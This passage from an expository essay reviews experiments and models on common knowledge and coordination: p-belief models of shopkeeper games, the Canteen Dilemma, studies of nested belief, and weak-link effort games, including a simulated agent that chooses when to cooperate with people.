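The remaining two strategies are forms of level-*k* reasoning. In iterated maximisation, a level-0 player joins if they think the probability of a high price is above *p\**, as though they could choose for both shopkeepers. A player at each higher level best-responds to a player one level below. Krafft (2017), in *A Rational Choice Framework for Collective Behavior*, describes iterated matching, in which level-0 players join with a probability equal to their belief that the price is high. Players at each higher level multiply that belief by the probability they assign to a partner one level below joining.

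### Finding common p-belief by removing states

To apply the first two strategies, Krafft and colleagues needed to calculate common *p*-belief. By Monderer and Samet's theorem, that means finding a *p*-evident event in which everyone also gives the high price a probability of at least *p*. An event is a set of possible states of the world, so in principle one could check every set. The messenger story has 18 possible states, which form 262,144 sets.

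The algorithm avoids this by starting with all the states. It finds the weakest relevant belief that either player holds in any of them and removes every state in which a player's belief is that weak. Removing one state can weaken beliefs in others, so it checks the remaining states again and keeps removing them until none has a belief that weak. Then it finds the new weakest belief and starts the next round.

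This shortcut is safe because two *p*-evident events, put together, make another *p*-evident event. For any *p* there is therefore a single largest event that qualifies, and the largest event for a higher *p* always lies inside the largest for a lower one. The algorithm only has to move inwards through this nest. It stops when the player whose beliefs it is calculating can rule out the next event, and it returns the level of the last one that the player considered possible. (Considering a *p*-evident event possible is enough. If the player's information fits any state in the event, the player must give the whole event a probability of at least *p*.)

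### The messenger model, worked by hand

Krafft and colleagues suppose that the price is high with probability 0.25 and that the messenger visits each of two shopkeepers with probability 0.5. Anyone he visits learns the price. The second shopkeeper, if visited, also learns whether the messenger visited the first.

At each visit, the messenger also has a one-half chance of being talkative. If he is talkative with the first shopkeeper, he reveals whether he will visit the second and whether he will be talkative there. If he is talkative with the second, he reveals whether he was talkative with the first.

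The algorithm starts with all 18 states. In some of them, a shopkeeper has learned that the price is low and therefore assigns probability 0 to a high price. The level of the whole set is 0.

Removing those states leaves ten. The price is high in nine of them, and in the other it is low but the messenger visits nobody. A shopkeeper who has heard nothing gives a high price a probability of 0.25, which is now the weakest belief, so the second event has a level of 0.25.

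Next, the algorithm removes every state in which someone has heard nothing. Four states remain, all with a high price and two visits, and they differ only in how talkative the messenger was. The second shopkeeper knows that both of them have heard the price. But if the messenger was not talkative with the first shopkeeper, she thinks the probability that he also visited the second is one half, so the level is 0.5.

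The algorithm then removes the two states in which the messenger was not talkative with the first shopkeeper. In one of the two remaining states, he was talkative with the first shopkeeper but not with the second. There, the second shopkeeper gives a probability of one half to the first having heard about the second visit, so the algorithm removes this state too. In the last state, the price is high and the messenger makes two visits and is talkative at both. Both shopkeepers are certain of everything, and the level is 1.

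| Event | States left | Weakest relevant belief |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that could happen | 18 | 0 |
| High price, or low price with no visits | 10 | 0.25 |
| High price and two visits | 4 | 0.5 |
| High price, two visits, talkative at both | 1 | 1 |

Krafft and colleagues report the same four levels.

They can now place each condition within the nested events. In the private condition, the baker is the first shopkeeper and learns that the messenger will not visit the butcher. The price is high but there is only one visit, so the state belongs to the second event but not the third. The baker's perceived common *p*-belief is 0.25.

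In the secondary condition, the baker is the second shopkeeper and knows that the messenger has visited the butcher without being talkative. In the tertiary condition, the baker is the first shopkeeper and knows that the messenger will visit the butcher without being talkative. Both states belong to the third event but not the fourth, so the perceived common *p*-belief is 0.5 in each.

The model for the loudspeaker case has four states, since the price is high or low and the loudspeaker either announces it or stays silent. The algorithm first removes the state with an announced low price. Then it removes the two silent states, where each shopkeeper gives a high price a probability of 0.25. This leaves only the state with an announced high price, which has a level of 1.

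### Why the two middle conditions tie

In the secondary condition, the butcher thinks there is only a one-half probability that the baker knows the price. In the tertiary condition, the butcher is certain that the baker knows the price, but thinks there is a one-half probability that the baker knows that the butcher knows it.

Common *p*-belief can be no higher than the weakest level in the chain allows, whether that level comes early or late. The messenger has given the shopkeepers another level of shared knowledge without removing the doubt, much as further emails do for Rubinstein's generals.

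The participants in the experiments behaved this way too. Someone who simply counted levels should have been more willing to join in the tertiary condition than in the secondary one, but about the same share joined in both. This seems to me the most interesting part of the model's success, because an ordinary level-*k* account would not predict it.

### How well the models fit

Krafft and colleagues compared each strategy with the choices people made when the joint profit was 1.1. For the two level-*k* strategies, they tried levels 0 to 5 and kept the best, which was level 1 for iterated maximisation and level 3 for iterated matching. Applying their formulas by hand gives the predictions below, next to Thomas's rounded figures.

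| Share joining | People | Rational *p*-belief | Matched *p*-belief | Iterated maximisation | Iterated matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 15% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 2% |
| Secondary | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| Tertiary | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 81% |
| Common | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Matched *p*-belief has the smallest average squared error. The two maximising strategies fit badly because they predict that everyone in the same condition will do the same thing, whereas people split evenly in the middle conditions. Iterated matching fits reasonably well and ranks second. Its main error is in the tertiary condition, where it overstates the share joining by about 30 percentage points. Krafft and colleagues looked for a version of iterated reasoning that predicted equal rates of joining in the middle conditions and still fit the extremes well, but could not find one.

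The researchers rightly describe their evidence as only suggestive. The comparison rests on four percentages, with no separate data for testing the account that did best. They also made two choices partly because doing so improved the fit.

One was the prior probability of a high price. In the matched model, the predicted share for the private condition equals this prior as long as it is no more than one half, so setting it at 0.25 makes the prediction 25%. If they had used an even chance, which they call the maximum entropy setting, the prediction would have been 50% for private, secondary and tertiary knowledge alike.

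Krafft and colleagues also had to choose how to read the private condition, in which the messenger tells the baker that he has not seen the butcher and can't say what the butcher knows. They take this to mean that the messenger does not intend to visit the butcher, but they acknowledge that he might just be unhelpful about his plans. On that second reading, the baker thinks there is an even chance that the butcher will get a visit, and the algorithm returns 0.5. The model would then predict that half of participants with private knowledge join, more than three times the observed share.

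The 50% in the middle conditions also comes from an assumption, since Krafft and colleagues assigned a probability of 50% to every event that a player was "not aware" of. The tie between the secondary and tertiary conditions depends less on that assumption, because it holds whenever the messenger is at least as likely to visit a shopkeeper as to be talkative once there. But if he visits half the time and is talkative on 80% of visits, the secondary condition stays at 50% while the tertiary one rises to 80%.

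Even a perfect fit would not show how individuals decide. A 50% share could mean that each participant is undecided and chooses more or less at random, or that half of them think the story gives good enough grounds for joining, half do not, and each does what seems best. Krafft and colleagues raise the second possibility, suggesting that the matched model may be approximating a mixture of interpretations. Asking the same people to decide many times, without telling them the results, would help to separate the two explanations.

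There is also a disagreement with Thomas and colleagues about whether common knowledge is a category or a matter of degree. The four original conditions cannot decide it, because the shares of 15%, 50% and 85% could reflect three categories or three points on a scale. A loudspeaker that the butcher hears only 90% or 70% of the time would be more informative. If people match on graded beliefs, participation should fall gradually as the loudspeaker becomes less reliable, and if they rely on a category, it should fall sharply at some point. (De Freitas and colleagues have since studied when people think that common knowledge exists, which is a different question from how much of it they need before taking a risk.)

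### Pairing a program with a person

Krafft and colleagues also asked whether the matched model would help a computer agent choose when to cooperate with a person. They simulated an agent in the partner's role in each of the four conditions and took the person's choices from the experimental data. In what they call the cognitive strategy, the agent assumes that the person is matching on common *p*-belief, works out how likely the person is to join, and chooses the action with the highest average payoff.

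They compared it with two simpler rules. An agent using the private heuristic joins whenever it knows the price is high. An agent using the pair heuristic joins only if it also knows that the other person knows the price is high.

The agent's information differs from the person's. In the private condition, the agent has heard nothing. In the secondary condition, it knows the price but not whether the person does, so it would join under the private heuristic but not under the pair heuristic. In the tertiary and common conditions, it knows that both of them know the price, so it would join under either heuristic.

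The payoffs are 1 for joint success, 0 for joining alone and *p\** for staying safe, so a higher *p\** makes joining riskier. Under the cognitive strategy, the agent expects the person to join with probability 0.375 in the secondary condition, 0.5 in the tertiary condition and 1 in the common condition. It joins in each case only when that figure is above *p\**. (With private knowledge it joins only if *p\** is below about 0.08.)

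Krafft and colleagues add up the agent's average payoffs over the four conditions and subtract what it would have earned by always staying safe. The calculation below uses Thomas's rounded percentages for the people.

| Risk threshold *p\** | Private heuristic | Pair heuristic | Cognitive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
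| 0.9 | −0.85 | −0.45 | −0.05 |

When the risk is low, an agent should join even if its partner has only a 50% chance of joining, and the private heuristic does as well as the cognitive strategy. When the risk is high, an agent should join only after hearing the loudspeaker. Neither heuristic makes that distinction, but the cognitive strategy does. In Krafft and colleagues' simulations, the cognitive strategy does worse than always staying safe only when the risk is very high. It does worse then because the agent expects everyone who hears the loudspeaker to join, when about 15% do not.

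The simulation's assumptions favor the agent. Krafft and colleagues chose their model of the person because it fitted these same data, and they assume that people would keep choosing in the same proportions across the whole range of *p\**. The invariance that Thomas and colleagues found covers only the payoffs they tested. If people become more cautious when joining is riskier, an agent that expects half of them to join in the tertiary condition will be wrong. The task also does not allow deliberate communication, so an agent that is unsure of its partner cannot ask.

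## Two colleagues and a canteen: mistaking shared knowledge for common knowledge

Thomas and colleagues told their participants exactly what the butcher and the baker knew about each other. In ordinary life people usually have to work this out, and they can get it wrong. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) devised a game called the Canteen Dilemma to test whether people can tell a few levels of shared knowledge from common knowledge.

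Two colleagues, Agnes and Bertram, come to work by bus and always arrive ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time, so if Agnes arrives at 8:40, Bertram may arrive at 8:30 or 8:50. Both would like to meet for coffee in the canteen, but they have time only if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise they should go straight to their offices. They cannot talk beforehand, and the worst outcome is for one to go to the canteen and the other to the office.

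### Why only the office is safe

If Agnes arrives at 9:00 or later, she has to go to her office. If she arrives at 8:50, the canteen is risky because Bertram may arrive at 9:00 and go to his office. If she arrives at 8:40, both of them are certain to be in time for the canteen. But Bertram may arrive at 8:50, and he may then go to his office because, for all he knows, Agnes will arrive at 9:00. The canteen is therefore risky at 8:40 too, and the same argument then applies to 8:30.

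Bolander and colleagues prove this. Suppose that a pair of strategies never produces a mismatch, and that Agnes goes to the canteen when she arrives at 8:10. Bertram may arrive at 8:20, so he has to go to the canteen at that time too. By the same reasoning, Agnes has to go at 8:30, Bertram at 8:40, Agnes at 8:50 and Bertram at 9:00, when there is no time for coffee. So the two can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office.

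An earlier cut-off does not help. If the two agreed to have coffee only when they arrived at 8:30 or earlier, they would miss each other whenever one arrived at 8:30 and the other at 8:40.

Arriving earlier does give Agnes more knowledge about what Bertram knows.

| Agnes arrives at | The most she can be sure of |
|---|---|
| 8:50 | She is in time herself |
| 8:40 | Both of them are in time |
| 8:30 | Bertram knows that both are in time |
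| 8:20 | Bertram knows that she knows it |
| 8:10 | Bertram knows that she knows that he knows it |

Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one level of shared knowledge, much as each delivered email did for Rubinstein's generals. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no arrival time is early enough to produce it.

### What the two candidate strategies pay

Each player starts with $10 and loses some of it every round. After choosing a place, players state how certain they are that their colleague chose the same one. The computer treats each answer as a probability and sets the loss accordingly.

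| Stated certainty | Probability | Both in canteen | Both in offices | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncertain | 0.5 | $0.69 | $1.39 | $1.39 |
| Slightly certain | 0.625 | $0.47 | $0.94 | $1.96 |
| Somewhat certain | 0.75 | $0.29 | $0.58 | $2.77 |
| Quite certain | 0.875 | $0.13 | $0.27 | $4.16 |
| Very certain | 0.99 | $0.01 | $0.02 | $9.21 |

A mismatch costs both players, each according to their own stated certainty. Going to the canteen at 9:00 or later counts as a mismatch.

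Bolander and colleagues prove that, when all pairs of arrival times are equally likely, only two joint strategies can be best. Either both players always go to the office, or both go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00. An earlier cut-off still leaves one pair of arrival times at which the players mismatch, and they also miss coffee together on some days when both arrive before 9:00.

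With arrivals from 8:10 to 9:10 there are six possible pairs of times, and the canteen strategy fails for one of them, 8:50 and 9:00. If both players always say they are very certain, the average loss in a round is about 9.21 × 1/6 + 0.01 × 5/6, or $1.54, which leaves $8.46. Always going to the office leaves $9.98 after one round and $9.80 after ten. Even with perfect luck, the canteen strategy could leave only $9.90 after ten rounds, so the players would be risking almost everything for ten cents. (The instructions gave 8:00 as the earliest arrival. That adds a seventh pair and raises $8.46 to about $8.67, which does not change the ranking.)

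This calculation is a little unfair to the canteen strategy, because a sensible player would not claim to be very certain at 8:50. If players who follow it say "very uncertain" at 8:50 and 9:00, when they have an even chance of a mismatch, their average loss falls to about $0.41 a round, which is still about twenty times the average loss from always going to the office.

### How people played

Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each played up to ten rounds with the same partner and kept whatever remained of the $10, on top of a $2 fee. After each round, each player saw when the other had arrived and where they had gone. In two further experiments, 80 and 42 students at the Technical University of Denmark played up to 30 rounds, starting with an imaginary $30.

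The online participants kept an average of $2.36, whereas two players who always went to the office would have kept $9.80 each. A game ended when either player ran out of money, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with money left. The students lost less per round, $0.83 in one class and $0.98 in the other, compared with $1.59 online, but they too ended with only about a quarter of their starting money.

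Hardly anyone who arrived at 8:30 or earlier saw a problem with going to the canteen. About 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 went, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 86% of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, almost half the pairs went to different places.

Practice did not help either. The share going to the canteen stayed near 90% at 8:40 and near 50% at 8:50 from the first round to the last. After a mismatch, players became less certain around those times, and the online participants went to the canteen slightly less often, but their next mismatches came at earlier arrival times. No group converged on the office, or on going to the canteen whenever there was time.

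After the game, Bolander and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they could have agreed with their colleague on a time at which the canteen was safe. About three-quarters chose a time from 8:30 to 8:50. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that no such time exists. Most participants (89%) also said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both colleagues had arrived before 9:00.

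Bolander and colleagues call this the curse of shared knowledge. In their view, people with a few levels of shared knowledge mistake it for common knowledge, so they do not notice the risk they are taking.

### The same game with cards

In the online version, participants might have gone to the canteen because they like coffee, and they could not be sure that their partner had read the same rules. Bolander and colleagues therefore ran a version without a story for 12 students in a classroom in Denmark and read the rules aloud to everyone. Each pair received two playing cards from 2 to 10 whose numbers differed by one. Each player looked at their own card and secretly chose a white or a black stone. Each player earned $2 if both chose white and both cards were below 9, or $1 if both chose black. After any other result, both players lost everything they had won so far.

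White stands for the canteen, and a 9 stands for arriving at 9:00. Participants chose white more than 90% of the time on a 6 and black more than 90% of the time on a 9, close to the results of the original game. On an 8, which stands for 8:50, they chose white only about 20% of the time, perhaps because the penalty was so clear.

In interviews afterwards, most of the students thought that white was safe on low enough numbers. A few saw the problem as they talked. One said that any limit would keep falling until the players always chose black, but had not considered doing so once the game had started. Another student asked the researcher at the end of the interview whether he or she had found an optimal number.

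### Is going to the canteen at 8:10 a mistake?

People can act as if they had common knowledge without believing they have it. Whether Agnes should go to the canteen depends on what Bertram is likely to do, and the results give a fair idea of that.

In the hot-dog game, a shopkeeper who worked alone earned the same whatever the other did. Agnes has no such option. If she goes to her office while Bertram is in the canteen, she loses as much as if she were in the canteen and he were in his office. Always going to the office therefore protects her from a ruinous loss only if Bertram always does the same.

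Suppose Agnes arrives at 8:10. Since early pairs met in the canteen more than 86% of the time, Bertram's chance of going there is at least 0.86. If she goes too and says she is somewhat certain, her average loss is 0.86 × 0.29 + 0.14 × 2.77, or about $0.64. If she goes to the office, she loses at least $1.39 on average, and she can keep the loss that low only by saying she is very uncertain. If she says she is very certain instead, she loses $9.21 at least 86% of the time.

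The same calculation works for later arrivals. In the table, Bertram's chance of going to the canteen is 90% at 8:30 and 8:40, 50% at 8:50 and zero at 9:00, and Agnes states the certainty that minimizes her expected loss.

| Agnes arrives at | Chance that Bertram goes to the canteen | Average loss in canteen | Average loss in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:10 | 0.86 | $0.64 | $1.39 |
| 8:40 | 0.70 | $0.90 | $1.39 |
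| 8:50 | 0.45 | $1.07 | $1.39 |

The canteen is clearly the best response at 8:10, and the scoring makes it the best response even at 8:50. A very uncertain player loses $1.39 in the office whatever happens, but in the canteen loses $1.39 only after a mismatch and $0.69 otherwise. The office becomes the better choice only when the chance of meeting Bertram in the canteen is below about 0.28. Agnes's risk threshold is therefore far lower than the 0.91 of the hot-dog game.

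What the early arrivals got wrong was their certainty. Saying "very certain" is the cheapest answer only if Bertram is at least 98% likely to come. If he is 86% likely to come, it costs an average of $1.30, about twice as much as "somewhat certain". (The scoring rule is partly to blame for muddying this. Bolander and colleagues say that it rewards honest answers, which is true for players who choose the office. For players who choose the canteen, it doubles the loss from a mismatch but not the loss from a match, so they do best to sound less certain than they are.)

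Agnes might also consider later rounds. She could go to her office at 8:10 and say she is very uncertain, which would cost her $1.39 but show Bertram that she always goes there. But if he was very certain that she would come to the canteen, her choice would cost him $9.21 of his $10 and nearly end the game. Several of the card players saw this difficulty. One called black dangerous because "if one person plays black, you lose everything".

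So a player who understood the proof, but had no reason to think their partner did, should still have gone to the canteen at 8:10. Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that the case for always going to the office depends on common knowledge that both players are rational. One student remarked that most people do not think even one step ahead of their partner, and another had never expected a partner holding a 4 or a 5 to think so many steps ahead. Strzalecki's account of the email game is similar, in that generals attack because they expect less sophisticated partners. In *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment*, Külpmann and Khantadze (2016) also attribute failures without common knowledge to differences in how players think, which they call cognitive types.

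Participants' answers about agreeing on a time are better evidence of a mistake than their choices are. If the two colleagues could have agreed on a cut-off beforehand, neither would need to guess how deeply the other reasons, but the plan would still fail whenever one arrived before the cut-off and the other after it. More than 96% of participants did not answer that no cut-off is safe. Some may have taken "safe" to mean "safe enough", but the interviews suggest that many really did believe in a risk-free cut-off. The 89% who spoke of common knowledge at 8:10 are weaker evidence, because in everyday speech the phrase can mean something that everybody knows. The question itself also explained it as both having arrived before 9:00, which anyone who arrives at 8:10 knows to be true.

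Most participants therefore seem to have misunderstood the game, but correcting one player's misunderstanding would not have saved that player much money. Both players would have needed to see that no cut-off was safe, and to expect each other to act on that knowledge.

The payoffs also complicate the comparison with the butcher and the baker. With two levels of shared knowledge, only about half of the participants in that game took the risk of working together, while nearly everyone in the canteen game went to the canteen with similar knowledge. Bolander and colleagues suggest that people choose well when an experimenter tells them what kind of knowledge they have, and badly when they have to work it out. That may be right, but staying out was risky only in the canteen game, so people who understood their situation equally well in both games should still have joined more often in that one.

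### What people infer from public events

People's behaviour in a game cannot show for certain what they believe about each other's knowledge, because a public signal could coordinate them without any such beliefs. De Freitas and colleagues point out that corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without thinking about one another. Their two studies, published in August 2026, therefore asked people directly what the characters in a story could know.

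In the first study, 60 people read short stories. In one of them, a car crashes in front of a garden that Edward shares with his neighbour Sally. In the public version, the two are watering the garden together and both see the crash. In the asymmetrical version, only Edward is outside, and Sally's roommate phones her to say that there has been a crash and that Edward saw it. In the reciprocal version, the roommate also tells Edward about the call.

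Participants rated how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts. The simplest was that a car had crashed, and the others had two, four or six levels of knowledge about knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues compared the ratings with those of an ideal observer, an imaginary reader who infers everything the story justifies and nothing more. After a public event, this reader would be fully certain at every level. After the phone call in the asymmetrical version, the reader would not conclude even that Edward thinks Sally knows he saw the crash, since nobody has told him so.

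When the event was public, average certainty fell from 87.7% for the crash itself to 76.2% for the first nested thought, then only slightly, to 74.1% and 72.5%, for the next two. People were much less certain about deeply nested thoughts when the characters had learned about the event separately. De Freitas and colleagues separated the two patterns statistically and found that the ideal observer's judgments explained 37% of the variation in average ratings, while a steady decline with depth explained 5%.

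The second study showed 57 people cartoons of the two security guards and the spilled coffee, to check that long sentences were not causing the errors. It added a private version, in which bookshelves hide the guards from each other, and a "doubly reciprocal" one, in which each guard later watches security footage and discovers that the other had seen them looking. When the guards were in full view of each other, people were again almost as certain of deeply nested knowledge as of the spill itself. In the private version, the ideal observer would have zero certainty about nested beliefs, but people still rated their certainty between 30.2% and 35.5%.

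Nobody can follow a thought with 18 levels, so De Freitas and colleagues asked about it indirectly. Participants chose which of three commentators they agreed with. One said the characters knew about each other's knowledge however many levels were added, another said they did not, and the third said there was no way to tell. In the written stories, 63.3% of participants agreed with the first commentator after a public event, compared with 23.3% in the asymmetrical version. As described earlier, the gap between public and private events was wider with the videos.

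These errors are of two opposite kinds. In what De Freitas and colleagues call recursion collapse, people lose track of nested beliefs and become unsure of levels that the event justifies. In recursion extrapolation, they treat private knowledge, or a few levels of shared knowledge, as if it had endless levels. Two of the researchers made the second error while designing the study. According to a footnote, they assumed that asymmetrical information justified two levels of nested belief until the third researcher noticed the mistake. Some of the excess in the ratings may have come from participants avoiding the ends of the scale, though the pattern of answers makes this unlikely to explain all of it.

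The Canteen Dilemma invites people to extrapolate from private information because it includes no public event. A public announcement that both colleagues had arrived before 9:00 would make that fact common knowledge, even if one of them had arrived at 8:50. Without an announcement, it is not common knowledge even when they arrive at 8:10 and 8:20. The two papers' findings are therefore compatible, since people mostly recognize common knowledge when an event is public, but some also infer it from private information that does not support it.

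The two studies disagree about how common the error is. De Freitas and colleagues find only a slight tendency to extrapolate, whereas Bolander and colleagues find that 89% of people call the situation at 8:10 common knowledge. The wording of the canteen question probably explains part of the difference, and De Freitas and colleagues also gave their participants the option of a commentator who denied that the characters had the knowledge. The cartoons likely matter too, because they show a bookshelf between the guards, which lets viewers see why each guard's knowledge of the other is limited. A player who arrives at 8:10 sees no such barrier and has to work through five more arrival times, from 8:20 to 9:00, to find where the chain of knowledge ends.

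## Groups that settle on the worst outcome in repeated play

Players of the Canteen Dilemma saw after every round what their partner had done, but they still kept failing to coordinate. In many games people learn from past play what to expect of one another, but sometimes they learn to expect the worst. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran the first large experiments on how this happens, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (1990).

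In the weak-link game, also called the minimum-effort game, a group's success depends on whoever does least. *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012) gives the example of an aircraft that cannot leave until crews have fuelled it, done the security checks, loaded the luggage and boarded the passengers. The slowest crew determines when it leaves, and the others gain nothing by finishing early.

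### Seven levels of effort

Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Higher numbers stand for more effort. In dollars, a player earns

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (the player's own number).

If everyone picks 7, each player earns 0.60 + 1.40 − 0.70, or $1.30. If one player picks 1 and the rest pick 7, that player earns $0.70 and the rest each earn 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.70, or $0.10. If everyone picks 1, each player earns $0.70.

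Any outcome in which all players pick the same number is an equilibrium, because no player gains by changing alone. A player who goes one higher pays 10 cents more without raising the group's lowest number. A player who goes one lower saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents because the group's lowest number falls. Dropping to 1 while everyone else is at 7 loses a player 60 cents overall.

A choice between 7 and 1 is a stag hunt with a risk threshold of (0.70 − 0.10)/(1.30 − 0.10), or one half. In a group, this means a player needs at least an even chance that every other member will pick 7. The same threshold applies to each step up the scale, which gains 10 cents if all the others are at least that high and loses 10 cents if anyone is lower. A player's best choice is therefore the median of the values they expect for the lowest number among the others, weighted by likelihood.

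### What the students did

In the experiments described by Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played for ten rounds. After each round, the experimenters normally announced only the lowest number chosen. First choices varied widely. After the third round, the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups, according to Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*. By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing 1.

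The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that a higher number could never reduce a player's earnings. 84% of the students picked 7 immediately, and 96% did so by the fifth round. Crawford takes this as evidence that they had understood their incentives all along, and that uncertainty about each other had led them to choose low numbers. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were picking 1 within five rounds, a faster collapse than the first.

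The rounds with free effort may have given the students less reason for confidence than those percentages suggest. If each member of a group of 15 has a 96% chance of picking 7, the chance that all 15 do is only about 54%. Some groups may well have kept hearing a low number after each round even though nearly everyone was picking 7.

Some of the same students, who had just been through two collapses, then played in pairs. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 still reached 7. Among students who got a new partner every round, choices showed no clear trend.

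### Why size matters so much

Suppose each of the other members has a 90% chance of picking 7, independently of the rest, and otherwise picks 1. The chance that all the others pick 7 is 0.9 in a pair, 0.59 in a group of six and 0.21 in a group of 16. Picking 7 therefore earns an average of $1.18 in the pair, $0.81 in the group of six and $0.35 in the group of 16. Picking 1 always earns $0.70. So a player with the same expectations of each person should pick 7 in a small group but 1 in a large one.

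Weber collected fifth-round results from several studies that used versions of this game. The last column of the table applies the one-half threshold to each group size.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 | How likely each other member must be to pick 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
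| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |

The sharpest drop comes between two players and three, and the arithmetic in the last column only partly explains it. Another difference is that the lower player in a pair can always raise the lowest number alone by choosing a higher one. In a group of three, two players may tie for the lowest number, and then neither can raise it without the other.

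Keeping the same partner also makes patience worthwhile. A player who stays at 7 while the partner is at 3 earns $0.50, which is $0.40 less than from matching the partner. If the partner moves up to 7 in the next round, the patient player earns $1.30 a round from then on and recovers the loss in one round. A player who changes partners every round loses the same $0.40, but strangers get most of the benefit. Crawford thinks that only students in fixed pairs tried to influence others' later choices.

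### How the lowest number keeps falling

Weber models the slide with a simple rule, adapted from later work by Crawford. Each player moves part of the way from their own last number towards the group's last minimum:

next number = (1 − λ) × own last number + λ × last lowest number + error.

Here λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The errors represent uncertainty about the other players and shrink with experience. If λ is one half, a player who picked 7 when the lowest number was 3 aims for 5 in the next round and, if the lowest number is still 3, for 4 in the round after.

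Without the errors, everyone would converge on 3 and stay there. But among 15 players, someone is likely to err downwards, which sets a new minimum for the others to move towards. An upward error by one player usually leaves the minimum unchanged, so the group's choices keep falling, and each player's caution gives the others good reason to be cautious.

In most sessions, the experimenters told players only the lowest choice. In a few, they announced everyone's choice, and Crawford judges from the results that the extra information made little difference to the outcome. Even a player who sees that 14 out of 15 people picked 7 does best to match the one who picked lower, if that person seems likely to do the same again.

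A related set of experiments from 1991 supports the idea that groups fall to the worst outcome because their payoffs depend on the lowest number anyone chooses. Van Huyck and colleagues instead paid groups of nine according to the group's median choice, with a penalty for being far from it. With three minor exceptions, every group converged completely on its first-round median within five or ten rounds. Some groups stayed at a mediocre number, but they did not drift lower, because one cautious person can hardly shift the median of nine. In both games players based their expectations on past play, and the payoff rule determined whether one person's doubts could spread to everyone.

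### Longer games and bigger rewards

In 1998 Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl Ehrhart reported an exception. One of their six groups of eight reached the best outcome when they played ten rounds, but five out of six did when they played 90. A longer game gives players more time to benefit from an early sacrifice, which plausibly explains the difference.

Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, tested whether longer games help groups reach the best outcome, using 78 groups of four in Copenhagen, and found little difference. Three of 38 groups reached it in ten-round games, and four of 40 did in 50-round games. In the first round the average choice was about 5, but the lowest number in a group averaged only about 2.6, and players who had chosen higher numbers mostly lowered them afterwards. Their design differed from the original, with smaller groups, a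 less generous return on effort and 50 rounds rather than 90. Still, they had enough groups to detect an effect much smaller than the original one. The original study had only six groups per condition, too few to give strong evidence about long games.

Gärtner and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by five in half the groups, which made no difference either. The risk threshold was two-thirds at both stakes, which helps to explain why. With low stakes, a player earned 0.90 kroner if everyone picked 7, nothing for picking 7 when someone else picked 1, and 0.60 for picking 1. With high stakes, the amounts were 4.50, 0 and 3.00, so the possible loss from picking 7 grew in the same proportion as the possible gain.

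A reward for success alone lowers the threshold for coordination. Devetag and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ananish Chaudhuri and Tirnud Paichayontvijit formed new groups of five every round. They tried a recommendation to choose the efficient number, sometimes read aloud, and a publicly announced bonus for coordinating. Only the bonus produced efficient coordination.

Bonuses should help less in larger groups. If Van Huyck and colleagues had paid everyone an extra dollar when all members picked 7, the threshold would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.27. In a group of five, each of the others would then need to be 72% likely to pick 7, instead of 84%. In a group of 16, the requirement would fall only from 95% to 92%, which is still high.

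Changing how a group divides its earnings may also help. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, find that groups coordinate better when members bargain over what they produced together than when they share it equally. Bargaining can discipline people who contribute little, but it also makes the return on effort less certain.

### Growing a group slowly

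Large organisations do coordinate outside the laboratory, and Weber suggests this is partly because most of them started small. He tested this with groups that ended up with 12 members. In all five groups that began with 12, the lowest number chosen fell to 1.

Nine other groups began with two players and grew over 22 rounds, almost always one person at a time. The newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. When these groups first played with all 12 members, the lowest number was 7 in three groups, between 3 and 5 in another three, and 1 in the remaining three. In the fourth round at full size, 30% of players in the groups that had grown slowly picked 7, compared with 5% in the groups that had started large.

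Starting with a pair and adding members did not prevent the worst outcome when newcomers knew nothing of the group's history. In all three such groups, the original pair reached 7, but the lowest number had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each group started below 7, so a single timid person did not cause the decline. A record of success seems to help only if newcomers know about it and existing members know that the newcomers do.

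Weber is cautious about these results. Players in the same group influence each other, so the conservative method is to count each group as one observation. By that method, the advantage of growing with a known history falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Perhaps the best evidence is that three groups of 12 played at 7, since none of the groups that started large ever did.

It is also easy to misjudge how fast a group should grow. In another experiment, Weber let one participant in each of four sessions act as manager and decide when to add people. All four added people too fast, and the lowest number chosen in their groups dropped. Two of the managers started again, added people more slowly, and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest numbers were 6 and 7.

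Groups can learn how the lowest number changes as well as what it is. In one of the nine sessions, it seemed to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and several members began lowering their choices in anticipation.

### Telling everyone to play 7

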